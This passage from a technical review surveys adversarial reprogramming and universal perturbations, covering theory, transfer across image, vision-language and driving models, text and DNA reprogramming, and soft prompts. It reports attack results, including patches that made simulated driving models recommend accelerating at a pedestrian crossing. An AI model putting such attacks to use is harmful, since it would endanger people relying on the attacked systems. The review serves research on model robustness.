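| Sum | 0 → 1 | 0 → −1 |

The program lets the network correctly classify two patterns that it otherwise can't distinguish. The mechanism is the same as in the two-unit example, and adding a constant to the network's output could not have this effect. With enough pixels, the attacker can bring the expected accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, provided the noise stays within certain limits. Wider networks can tolerate more noise.

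The theorem is narrower than the experiments in some ways. Its tasks are simple, and its program covers the whole input, including the data. The proof shows that a program exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

Training can also make reprogramming impossible. Englert and Lazić consider training data in which any two examples of the same class point in broadly the same direction, and any two from different classes are at least 90 degrees apart. If training continues indefinitely in very small steps, each unit's weights converge to a multiple of one of two vectors, v₊ or v₋, or to zero. The network then behaves as if it had only two units, however many it has, which leaves an attacker almost nothing to switch on or off.

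For a fixed label mapping, about half of all patterns φ then point the wrong way. For these patterns, no program of any size can do much better than guessing. For example, with 1,000 pixels, a 40% chance that noise flips each pixel, and a 120-degree angle between φ and v₊ − v₋, accuracy is at most 50.3%. The result does not cover an attacker who sees the task first and swaps the two labels.

A similar loss of variety might explain why the networks that read Chinese digits failed. But those networks had ten classes, and Zheng and colleagues trained them for only ten passes through the data. These conditions are far from the theorem's. Englert and Lazić left experiments on long training to later work.

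### Setting the biases freely

A frame can change the first-layer biases only in the combinations that its pixels allow. Williams, Payeur and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, study networks without this restriction. All the weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts each hidden unit's bias separately. They prove that such a network can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs if its hidden layer is wide enough. The proof starts from an ordinary network that approximates the function. Among enough random units, some will have nearly the same weights as that network's units, and very low biases can switch off the rest. The widths in the proof are enormous, and Williams and colleagues treat it as a proof of existence, not as a guide to how wide a network needs to be.

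In practice, 32,000 hidden units were enough for seven tasks, which involved pictures of clothing and characters from six writing systems. The network used the same weights for every task and changed only the biases. On most tasks, it was about as accurate as a network of the same size in which all 25 million parameters were trained. The activity of many units varied strongly across the pictures of one task but little across those of the others. Units also tended to have higher biases on the tasks in which they were more active, as one would expect if low biases switched them off on the other tasks.

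Williams and colleagues also measured a change in processing directly. They trained only the biases of a recurrent network, which are constants added to the units' inputs, to produce a regular wave. They then computed how strongly each unit's activity responded to that of the others. These responses are the network's effective connections, and training had given them the structure that produces an oscillation, even though the weights had not changed.

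### Untrained image classifiers that work

Experiments by Englert and Lazić support the suspicion about poor scaling. Modern image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale signals using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, the recorded mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so these layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network, let the layers record the mean and variance, and then froze the network. The networks received no real pictures or labels before the attack.

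They combined digits and programs in two ways. One was the usual frame. The other stretched the digit to the full size of the image and blended it with the program, so that the digit contributed only 4.6% of each pixel value. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, averaged over five random networks for the 2022 results:

| Untrained network | Frame, 2018 | Frame at its best size, 2022 | Blend, 2022 |
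|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| Inception v3 | 45.4% | 81.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 74.5% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 17.6% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 10.3% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

More computation does not explain the improvement. Fitting each program took 1.2 million pictures, at most a quarter of the number Elsayed and colleagues used for their untrained networks. Zheng and colleagues' untrained EfficientNet got 11.8% of MNIST digits right both before and after fitting.

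Some of the averages hide large differences between runs. With certain frame sizes, fitting failed completely on some random networks and worked on others. Some of the earlier failures were therefore probably due to optimisation problems, not a lack of suitable programs.

These accuracies are below the 95% to 97.5% that trained networks reached with a frame. MNIST is also an easy test, since logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, gets about 92% of the digits right from the raw pixels. On harder tasks, the blend reached 70% to 77% for pictures of clothing and 43% to 76% for handwritten Japanese characters. The experiments show that reprogramming can work without learned features, but Englert and Lazić did not try CIFAR-10 on untrained networks, so learned features may still matter for a task like that.

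Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, consider Englert and Lazić's setting too restricted to explain how reprogramming works in general. Their theory compares how the network's outputs for any two inputs change when the adjustable parameters change slightly. If both outputs change in almost the same way, no adjustment can easily give the two inputs different answers. Under further assumptions, one of which they say nobody can check in practice, a model that fits its original task better is also easier to reprogram. Their experiments supported this for two of three types of network. But with a frame, the reprogrammed networks got only 7% to 16% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, which is close to guessing. They got 38% to 48% right with an input layer that transforms each picture, which is not a fixed perturbation.

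### Soft prompts and coin flips

The effect of a perturbation also depends on the network's architecture. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) placed six fitted lists of numbers, called a soft prompt, in front of every input to a small network that predicts coin flips. They tested an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, and a transformer, the type behind current language models. The soft prompt had very little effect on an untrained LSTM but made an untrained transformer predict almost as well as possible. The transformer's predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for fitting.

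The trained networks show how a fixed input can change a network's answers without changing how it computes them. Genewein and colleagues had trained them on flips of coins with every possible bias, so they learned to estimate a coin's bias from the flips so far. A soft prompt could make them predict perfectly for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In theory, the prompt works like evidence from earlier flips, and the network still estimates the bias in the same way. When the coin was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%, adjusting the weights could make the networks predict perfectly, but no soft prompt could. Strong evidence for one bias is evidence against the other, so a prompt can't rule out every bias except these two.

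### Context as a change of weights

In a transformer, a soft prompt takes some of the attention that would otherwise go to the words of the input. Suppose a word's attention weights on two other words are 0.75 and 0.25, and a soft prompt then takes 20% of its attention. The weights fall to 0.6 and 0.2, but their ratio is still three to one. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes a common view, based on work by Petrov and others, that soft prompts can therefore only add a bias to the layer's output.

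But the prompt's share of attention depends on the word. The prompt changes the result much more for a word that gives it 60% of its attention than for one that gives it 20%, so the bias is not constant. Later layers also receive altered inputs, so the ratios there can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that prompts changed attention patterns significantly, and that longer prompts changed them more. *All You Need is One* (2025), however, found that soft prompts in the language model T5-Base paid attention mostly to one another and interacted little with the input words. This is weaker evidence against the program view than it may seem, because a prompt can influence the words by receiving their attention, without paying attention to them.

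*Learning without training* (2025) proves that, in a transformer block, adding context has exactly the same effect on the output as changing the next layer's weights by a simple matrix, plus a vector in some designs. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to more recent designs. This equivalence seems at first to show that a prompt changes how the network processes its input.

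However, the equivalent change of weights depends on the input, so even a perturbation that only adds a constant to the output has one. Suppose a model computes 3x and a perturbation adds 4 to the output. At x = 2, the output rises from 6 to 10, as if the weight were 5. At x = 4, it rises from 12 to 16, as if the weight were 4. Each weight gives the exact output for its input, but the model still processes x in the same way. The equivalence would be evidence for a program only if a single change of weights reproduced the prompt's effect on many different inputs.

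### A measurement that would decide the matter

The results rule out the simplest version of each view. Fixed shifts in the scores almost certainly can't explain the counting frame, so the shared-direction view would also have to include how shifts interact with the network's nonlinearities. The adapter view can't depend on learned features or similar tasks, though it can still depend on varied features. For the program view, switching units off is a proven mechanism, but the proof is about simple patterns and doesn't show that Inception V3 counts this way.

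Researchers could test this by measuring the interaction inside a reprogrammed network. They would put many pictures into a blank frame and record the activity in one layer, then do the same with the fitted frame. The average difference in activity is the frame's constant shift. They would then add only this shift to the blank-frame activity for each picture and let the rest of the network compute a label.

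At the input, this reproduces the network's normal answers because the frame is itself a constant addition. Researchers could repeat the test at deeper layers, up to the final scores. If the answers stayed correct throughout, the frame would be acting as a shared direction. If accuracy collapsed at some layer, the task would require the interaction in the earlier layers.

To separate a program from an adapter, researchers would also train a simple linear classifier to read the right answer from each layer's activity when the input is shown in a blank frame. If the classifier did as well as the reprogrammed network, the fitted frame would only be selecting information that was already accessible. If the answer became readable only with the fitted frame, the frame would have changed what the network computes. *You Only Reprogram Once* ran roughly this test on the final scores and found that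 a linear rule was enough for most of its tasks, but not for house numbers. The same test would work for a soft prompt in a transformer.

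## How far a perturbation can be reused on other inputs, models and kinds of data

Like software, a perturbation might be reusable in several ways. It might work on new inputs for the same task, on other models, on other kinds of data, or in combination with other perturbations. There is strong evidence that perturbations can work on new inputs, but little evidence that they can be combined.

### New inputs and new collections of pictures

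A universal perturbation has to work on new inputs, and the 2016 perturbations fooled models almost as often on unseen ImageNet photographs as on the ones they were fitted to. A harder test uses pictures from other collections. *X-Transfer Attacks* fitted a perturbation to ImageNet photographs and tested it on eight collections, including food, cars and traffic signs. The models were CLIP encoders, which classify a picture by finding the closest of several sentences, such as "an image of a ship". The perturbation removed between 57% and 98% of the encoders' accuracy, depending on the collection. The loss on ImageNet was 63%, among the smaller ones. In a smaller version of the experiment, fitting the perturbation to a different photo collection made little difference.

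The label a perturbation produces depends on which labels are available. The same perturbation made one encoder label 88% of CIFAR-10 pictures as "ship", 76% of traffic signs as a warning of ice, and 31% of scenes as "cheese factory". This is roughly what we would expect if the encoder responds to one strong pattern and picks the closest available label. The pattern does not always dominate, since the most common label on ImageNet covered only 18% of pictures.

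When a model takes several images at once, the attacker may not need to perturb them all. *LAMP* includes a loss term that makes the perturbed images disturb how the model handles the clean ones.

### Causing errors in other models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six ImageNet perturbations on the other five networks. Each row of the table shows the fooling rates of one perturbation:

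| Fitted to | On that network | Average on the other five | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
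| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |

Perturbations fitted to one network fooled other networks on 39% to 74% of images, with an average of 52%, compared with 84% on the original network. The four highest transfer rates were between networks with closely related designs (VGG-F with CaffeNet, and VGG-16 with VGG-19), and no other pair exceeded 64%. The rate can also depend on the direction of transfer. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 57% of images, but the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 39%.

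Random noise of this size would do much less, so the networks must share some weakness. But they were all trained on ImageNet, so the table can't show how much of that weakness comes from the training data.

Transfer between vision-language models is weaker. The attack by Fang and colleagues, which also replaces one word in each caption, made an average of 89% of caption searches fail on the model it was fitted to. On the other five models, the average was 36%, ranging from 15% to 66%. The perturbations also transferred to a different task, caption writing. One fitted to break image-caption matching in the model TCL lowered the quality score of captions written by the model BLIP from 133 to 89. A perturbation fitted to BLIP itself lowered the score to 63.

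In *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe limited transfer as a common problem. They attribute it to loss functions that treat images and text symmetrically, and report better transfer with an asymmetric loss.

Attackers can also fit one perturbation to many models. The method in *X-Transfer Attacks* draws on a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders. At each step, it picks a few encoders that the current perturbation disturbs least, with a bonus for those it has rarely picked, and adjusts the perturbation against them. On nine encoders outside the pool, the average loss of accuracy rose with the size of the pool:

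| Encoders in the pool | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The selection rule contributes little. With 16 encoders, random selection gave 66.9%. The variety of the pool seems to matter more, although each doubling of its size brought a smaller gain.

The same researchers tried a patch with no limit on pixel changes and only a penalty on its area. It removed 50% of the accuracy with a pool of 16 encoders, 56% with 32 and 96% with 64. They also reduced the area penalty each time the pool grew, so the jump at 64 may be due to a larger patch. The results on two encoders adversarially trained against very small changes are more reliable. The patch removed 96% of the accuracy of both, while the norm-bounded perturbation removed only 13% and 7%.

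### Causing a chosen output in other models

A perturbation meant to produce a chosen output should transfer less well than one meant to cause any error, since a classifier with 1,000 labels can be wrong in 999 ways. The evidence from models that write free text mostly supports this. The noise that Liu and Lao tested changed answers far more often than it produced any of the chosen content, although they had fitted it on some of the tested models.

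*X-Transfer Attacks* tested targeted perturbations with ten target sentences, such as "A great white shark flying over a bridge". The researchers asked four vision-language models to caption perturbed photographs and measured the overlap with the target sentence using BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. With the 64-encoder pool, the scores were between 11 and 18 out of 100. BLEU-4 misses paraphrases. One model described a perturbed city skyline as "a photo of a shark flying over a city", which conveys most of the target. When the target was a threat to destroy all of someone's belongings, one model described a cityscape with luggage and bags, which conveys a fragment of the meaning but not the threat.

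The pattern does not hold when the model only has to choose from a list. The researchers added the target sentence to each list of classes, and unseen encoders picked it for 80% of images. Each of these choices is also a classification error, so the chosen output transferred about as well as errors in general in this test.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report another strong result for chosen outputs. They fitted patches that could use the full range of pixel values to three driving models, and placed them on a simulated bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing. The patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. The table shows how often it did:

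| Patch fitted to | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD. The paper gives the ratio of the two success rates as 0.85, but its formula gives 1.01. In a second scenario, a billboard meant to make the models turn right towards a barrier succeeded 62% to 74% of the time on models it had not been fitted to.

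These figures are less general than they look, because each patch had to work in only one scene, with five simulated drives per combination. A driving model also has few actions to choose from. At the crossing, a patch could succeed just by making the model miss the pedestrian, because driving on is the normal action on an empty road. That does not explain the right turn, so some chosen outputs do seem to transfer. Transfer probably depends more on the number of possible outputs than on whether the attacker chose a specific one.

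### Moving an adversarial program to another model

An adversarial program's task is harder, because the correct output differs from input to input. Elsayed and colleagues fitted a separate program for each network. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of moving a program to another network, in *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They write that no earlier work on visual prompting had studied the question.

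In one study, researchers fitted a 30-pixel frame around each picture to improve one vision-language model's answers on a task, then used the same frame with other models. Frames made with existing methods helped the other models only modestly and sometimes made them much worse. This may be because the frame mixes different classes together in the models' internal features, as plots showed for CIFAR-10 pictures on two models that had not been used for fitting. Without the frame, the classes formed separate groups.

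Zhang and colleagues then added two terms to the loss:

L = L_task + λ₁ · ½‖f(framed picture) − f(plain picture)‖² − λ₂ · S

Here f computes the features of the model used for fitting. The first added term penalises changes that the frame makes to these features. S is high when CLIP rates the framed picture as a good match for a description of the right answer. Frames fitted with this loss improved the overall performance of six models on ten datasets, which included recognition and counting tasks.

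A learned frame can transfer between models, and it transferred better when the researchers discouraged it from changing the features and tied it to meanings that CLIP also recognises. A frame trained this way is closer to an adapter than to a program that imposes a new computation.

The test is also easier to pass than one that moved the counting frame to another classifier. A vision-language model receives the question in words and can often answer it without a frame, so it could still answer correctly if the frame had no effect. Inception V3 would not be expected to answer "tiger shark" for four squares without the frame. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a program like the counting frame, fitted to one classifier, can perform its task on another.

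### Text and DNA

Attackers can't add coloured pixels to a sentence, so they need a different kind of input function to reprogram text classifiers. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) rewrite each input using a learned table. For each position, the table gives a probability for every word in the classifier's vocabulary, based on five neighbouring letters or words from the new task's input. The attacker draws one word for each position and submits the resulting sequence to the classifier.

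One attack used a question classifier to guess the origin of surnames. A substitution table turned "Murphy" into a meaningless string of words that included "world", "city" and "university". The classifier labelled the string a question about a location, which the attacker had mapped to "Scottish".

The results below are for attacks with access to the weights. The last column shows the accuracy of a network of the same type trained directly on the new task:

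| Original task → new task | Network | Reprogrammed | Reprogrammed, untrained weights | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → surnames | LSTM | 97.0% | 44.3% | 99.9% |
| Questions → surnames | CNN | 99.2% | 93.1% | 99.8% |
| Surnames → questions | CNN | 97.6% | 33.5% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews → Arabic tweets | LSTM | 88.3% | 50.5% | 87.3% |
| Film reviews → Arabic tweets | CNN | 87.0% | 84.3% | 88.0% |

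With only the predicted labels to learn from, attacks reached between 69% and 95% across all the combinations tested.

To check that the table was not solving the task by itself, the researchers trained a one-layer network that also looked at five neighbouring symbols. It reached only 72% on surnames, 84% on questions and 75% on tweets. They conclude that the attack exploits what the larger networks had learned. This is convincing for the LSTM, because an untrained LSTM did no better than guessing on tweets. It is less convincing for the CNN, where learned weights added only 3 points on tweets. The table is also far from simple, since the one for tweets has almost 48 million entries (5 × 955 × 10,000), fitted to 1,600 examples.

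The same group later made image classifiers read text and DNA, in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021). They learned a small square picture for every word, or for every letter of the DNA alphabet, and laid these pictures out in order like tiles. Ten ImageNet labels stood for each answer. The table shows results for the classifier EfficientNet-B4, next to a simple method that counts words or short sequences and the better of two neural networks trained from scratch:

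| Task | Reprogrammed | Reprogrammed, untrained weights | Counting | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 87.3% | 50.3% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| News topics, 4 classes | 90.5% | 24.9% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 96.8% | 19.6% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| DNA splice junctions, 3 classes | 92.0% | 50.2% | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| DNA wrapped around a protein, 2 classes | 80.2% | 51.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

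The text results are weak evidence of a sophisticated computation, because counting words does slightly better. The splice-junction results are stronger evidence, because the order of the letters matters there and counting does badly. A vision transformer reached 95.3% on this task, 2 percentage points more than the best network trained from scratch, though that is a difference of only about ten of the 490 test sequences. When Neekhara and colleagues hid the tiles in a photograph under an L∞ bound of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the transformer's accuracy was still 95.1%.

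Learned image features were not always necessary. A vision transformer with random weights had the highest accuracy on film reviews, but on DNA the trained transformer did much better than the random one.

In all these experiments, the attacker reuses the network rather than the perturbation, and fits a new table or set of tiles for each new kind of data. Neither is a universal perturbation in the strict sense, because the rule for changing the input is fixed but the change itself depends on the input.

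### Prompts that act as programs

Image classifiers offer little chance to combine perturbations, because two frames occupy the same pixels. Language models offer more, because one prefix (a fixed piece of text or list of numbers placed before every input) can be followed by another, and the model can write down intermediate results and read them again.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given: On the Turing Completeness of Prompting*, prove that there is a transformer of fixed size that can in principle compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt lists instructions for a simple abstract machine. The transformer carries them out one at a time and writes each step into its output, which serves as its memory. For instance, a prompt for checking whether a string has an even number of 1s would contain instructions for moving along the string and switching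 between "even" and "odd" at each 1.

In this construction, prompts have the features of programs that adversarial perturbations lack. They use a known set of instructions, so a programmer can write them by hand and combine two programs into a longer one. But the proof relies on several assumptions:

- The researchers choose the transformer's weights to carry out these instructions. The weights do not come from training on text.
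- The model can write as many steps as the computation needs, whereas a real model has a limited context.
- Its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the computation, while real hardware has a fixed precision.
- Attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, instead of being spread over all of them as in ordinary models.

The first assumption matters most here. The theorem proves only that some transformer can run every program. A transformer of the same size with all-zero weights gives the same output for every prompt. A trained model lies somewhere between these extremes, and only experiments on that model can show where.

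Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) study the limits in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Prefix-tuning is a form of soft prompting in which an engineer fits extra vectors for every attention layer. Their proof is the basis for the view, mentioned earlier, that soft prompts can only add a bias to a layer's output. For a prefix of one vector, the output at a given position becomes

(1 − a) · (output without the prefix) + a · v,

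where v is a fixed vector and a is the share of attention that the prefix takes.

They illustrated the consequences with small transformers. After training a model to sort numbers in ascending order, they could not find a prefix that made it sort in descending order. When they trained a model on several tasks, including both kinds of sorting and adding a constant, a prefix could select one of them. A prefix could also make the model perform a new task that combined familiar skills, sorting the numbers and adding 1 to each, but it failed on an unrelated counting task. The successful combination was modest, and it joined skills the model had learned rather than two existing prefixes.

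The limit is exact only for a single layer. The experiments also used small models, and a failed search does not prove that no suitable prefix exists. A later paper by the same researchers, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), proves that a long enough prefix can make a transformer, again with specially chosen weights, approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This theorem is compatible with the earlier limit because the two concern different models, and a prefix can do much more if the weights provide the right operations.

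### Portability compared with ordinary software

An adversarial program works well on new inputs but poorly in most other kinds of reuse, judged by the standards of ordinary programs. Its dependence on one set of weights does not disqualify it as a program, since machine code also runs on only one family of processors. Machine code is still useful because many people own those processors, and many people can likewise download identical copies of a popular model. A counting frame for Inception V3 should work on every exact copy.

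An old frame is not guaranteed to have the same effect on a retrained or updated network. Programs are easier to carry over, because processor manufacturers usually make sure that new versions still run old code, and a programmer can recompile the source code for a different processor. The closest equivalent to recompiling is fitting a new frame to the example pictures and their answers. For the counting frame, that required millions of pictures and access to the new network's gradients.

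Written instructions transfer between models more easily than a learned frame does. The question "How many squares are there?" can work on many vision-language models because their developers trained them on the same human language. Methods that improve a frame's transfer partly make up for the lack of a shared language by fitting the frame to many models at once or tying it to features that several models share.
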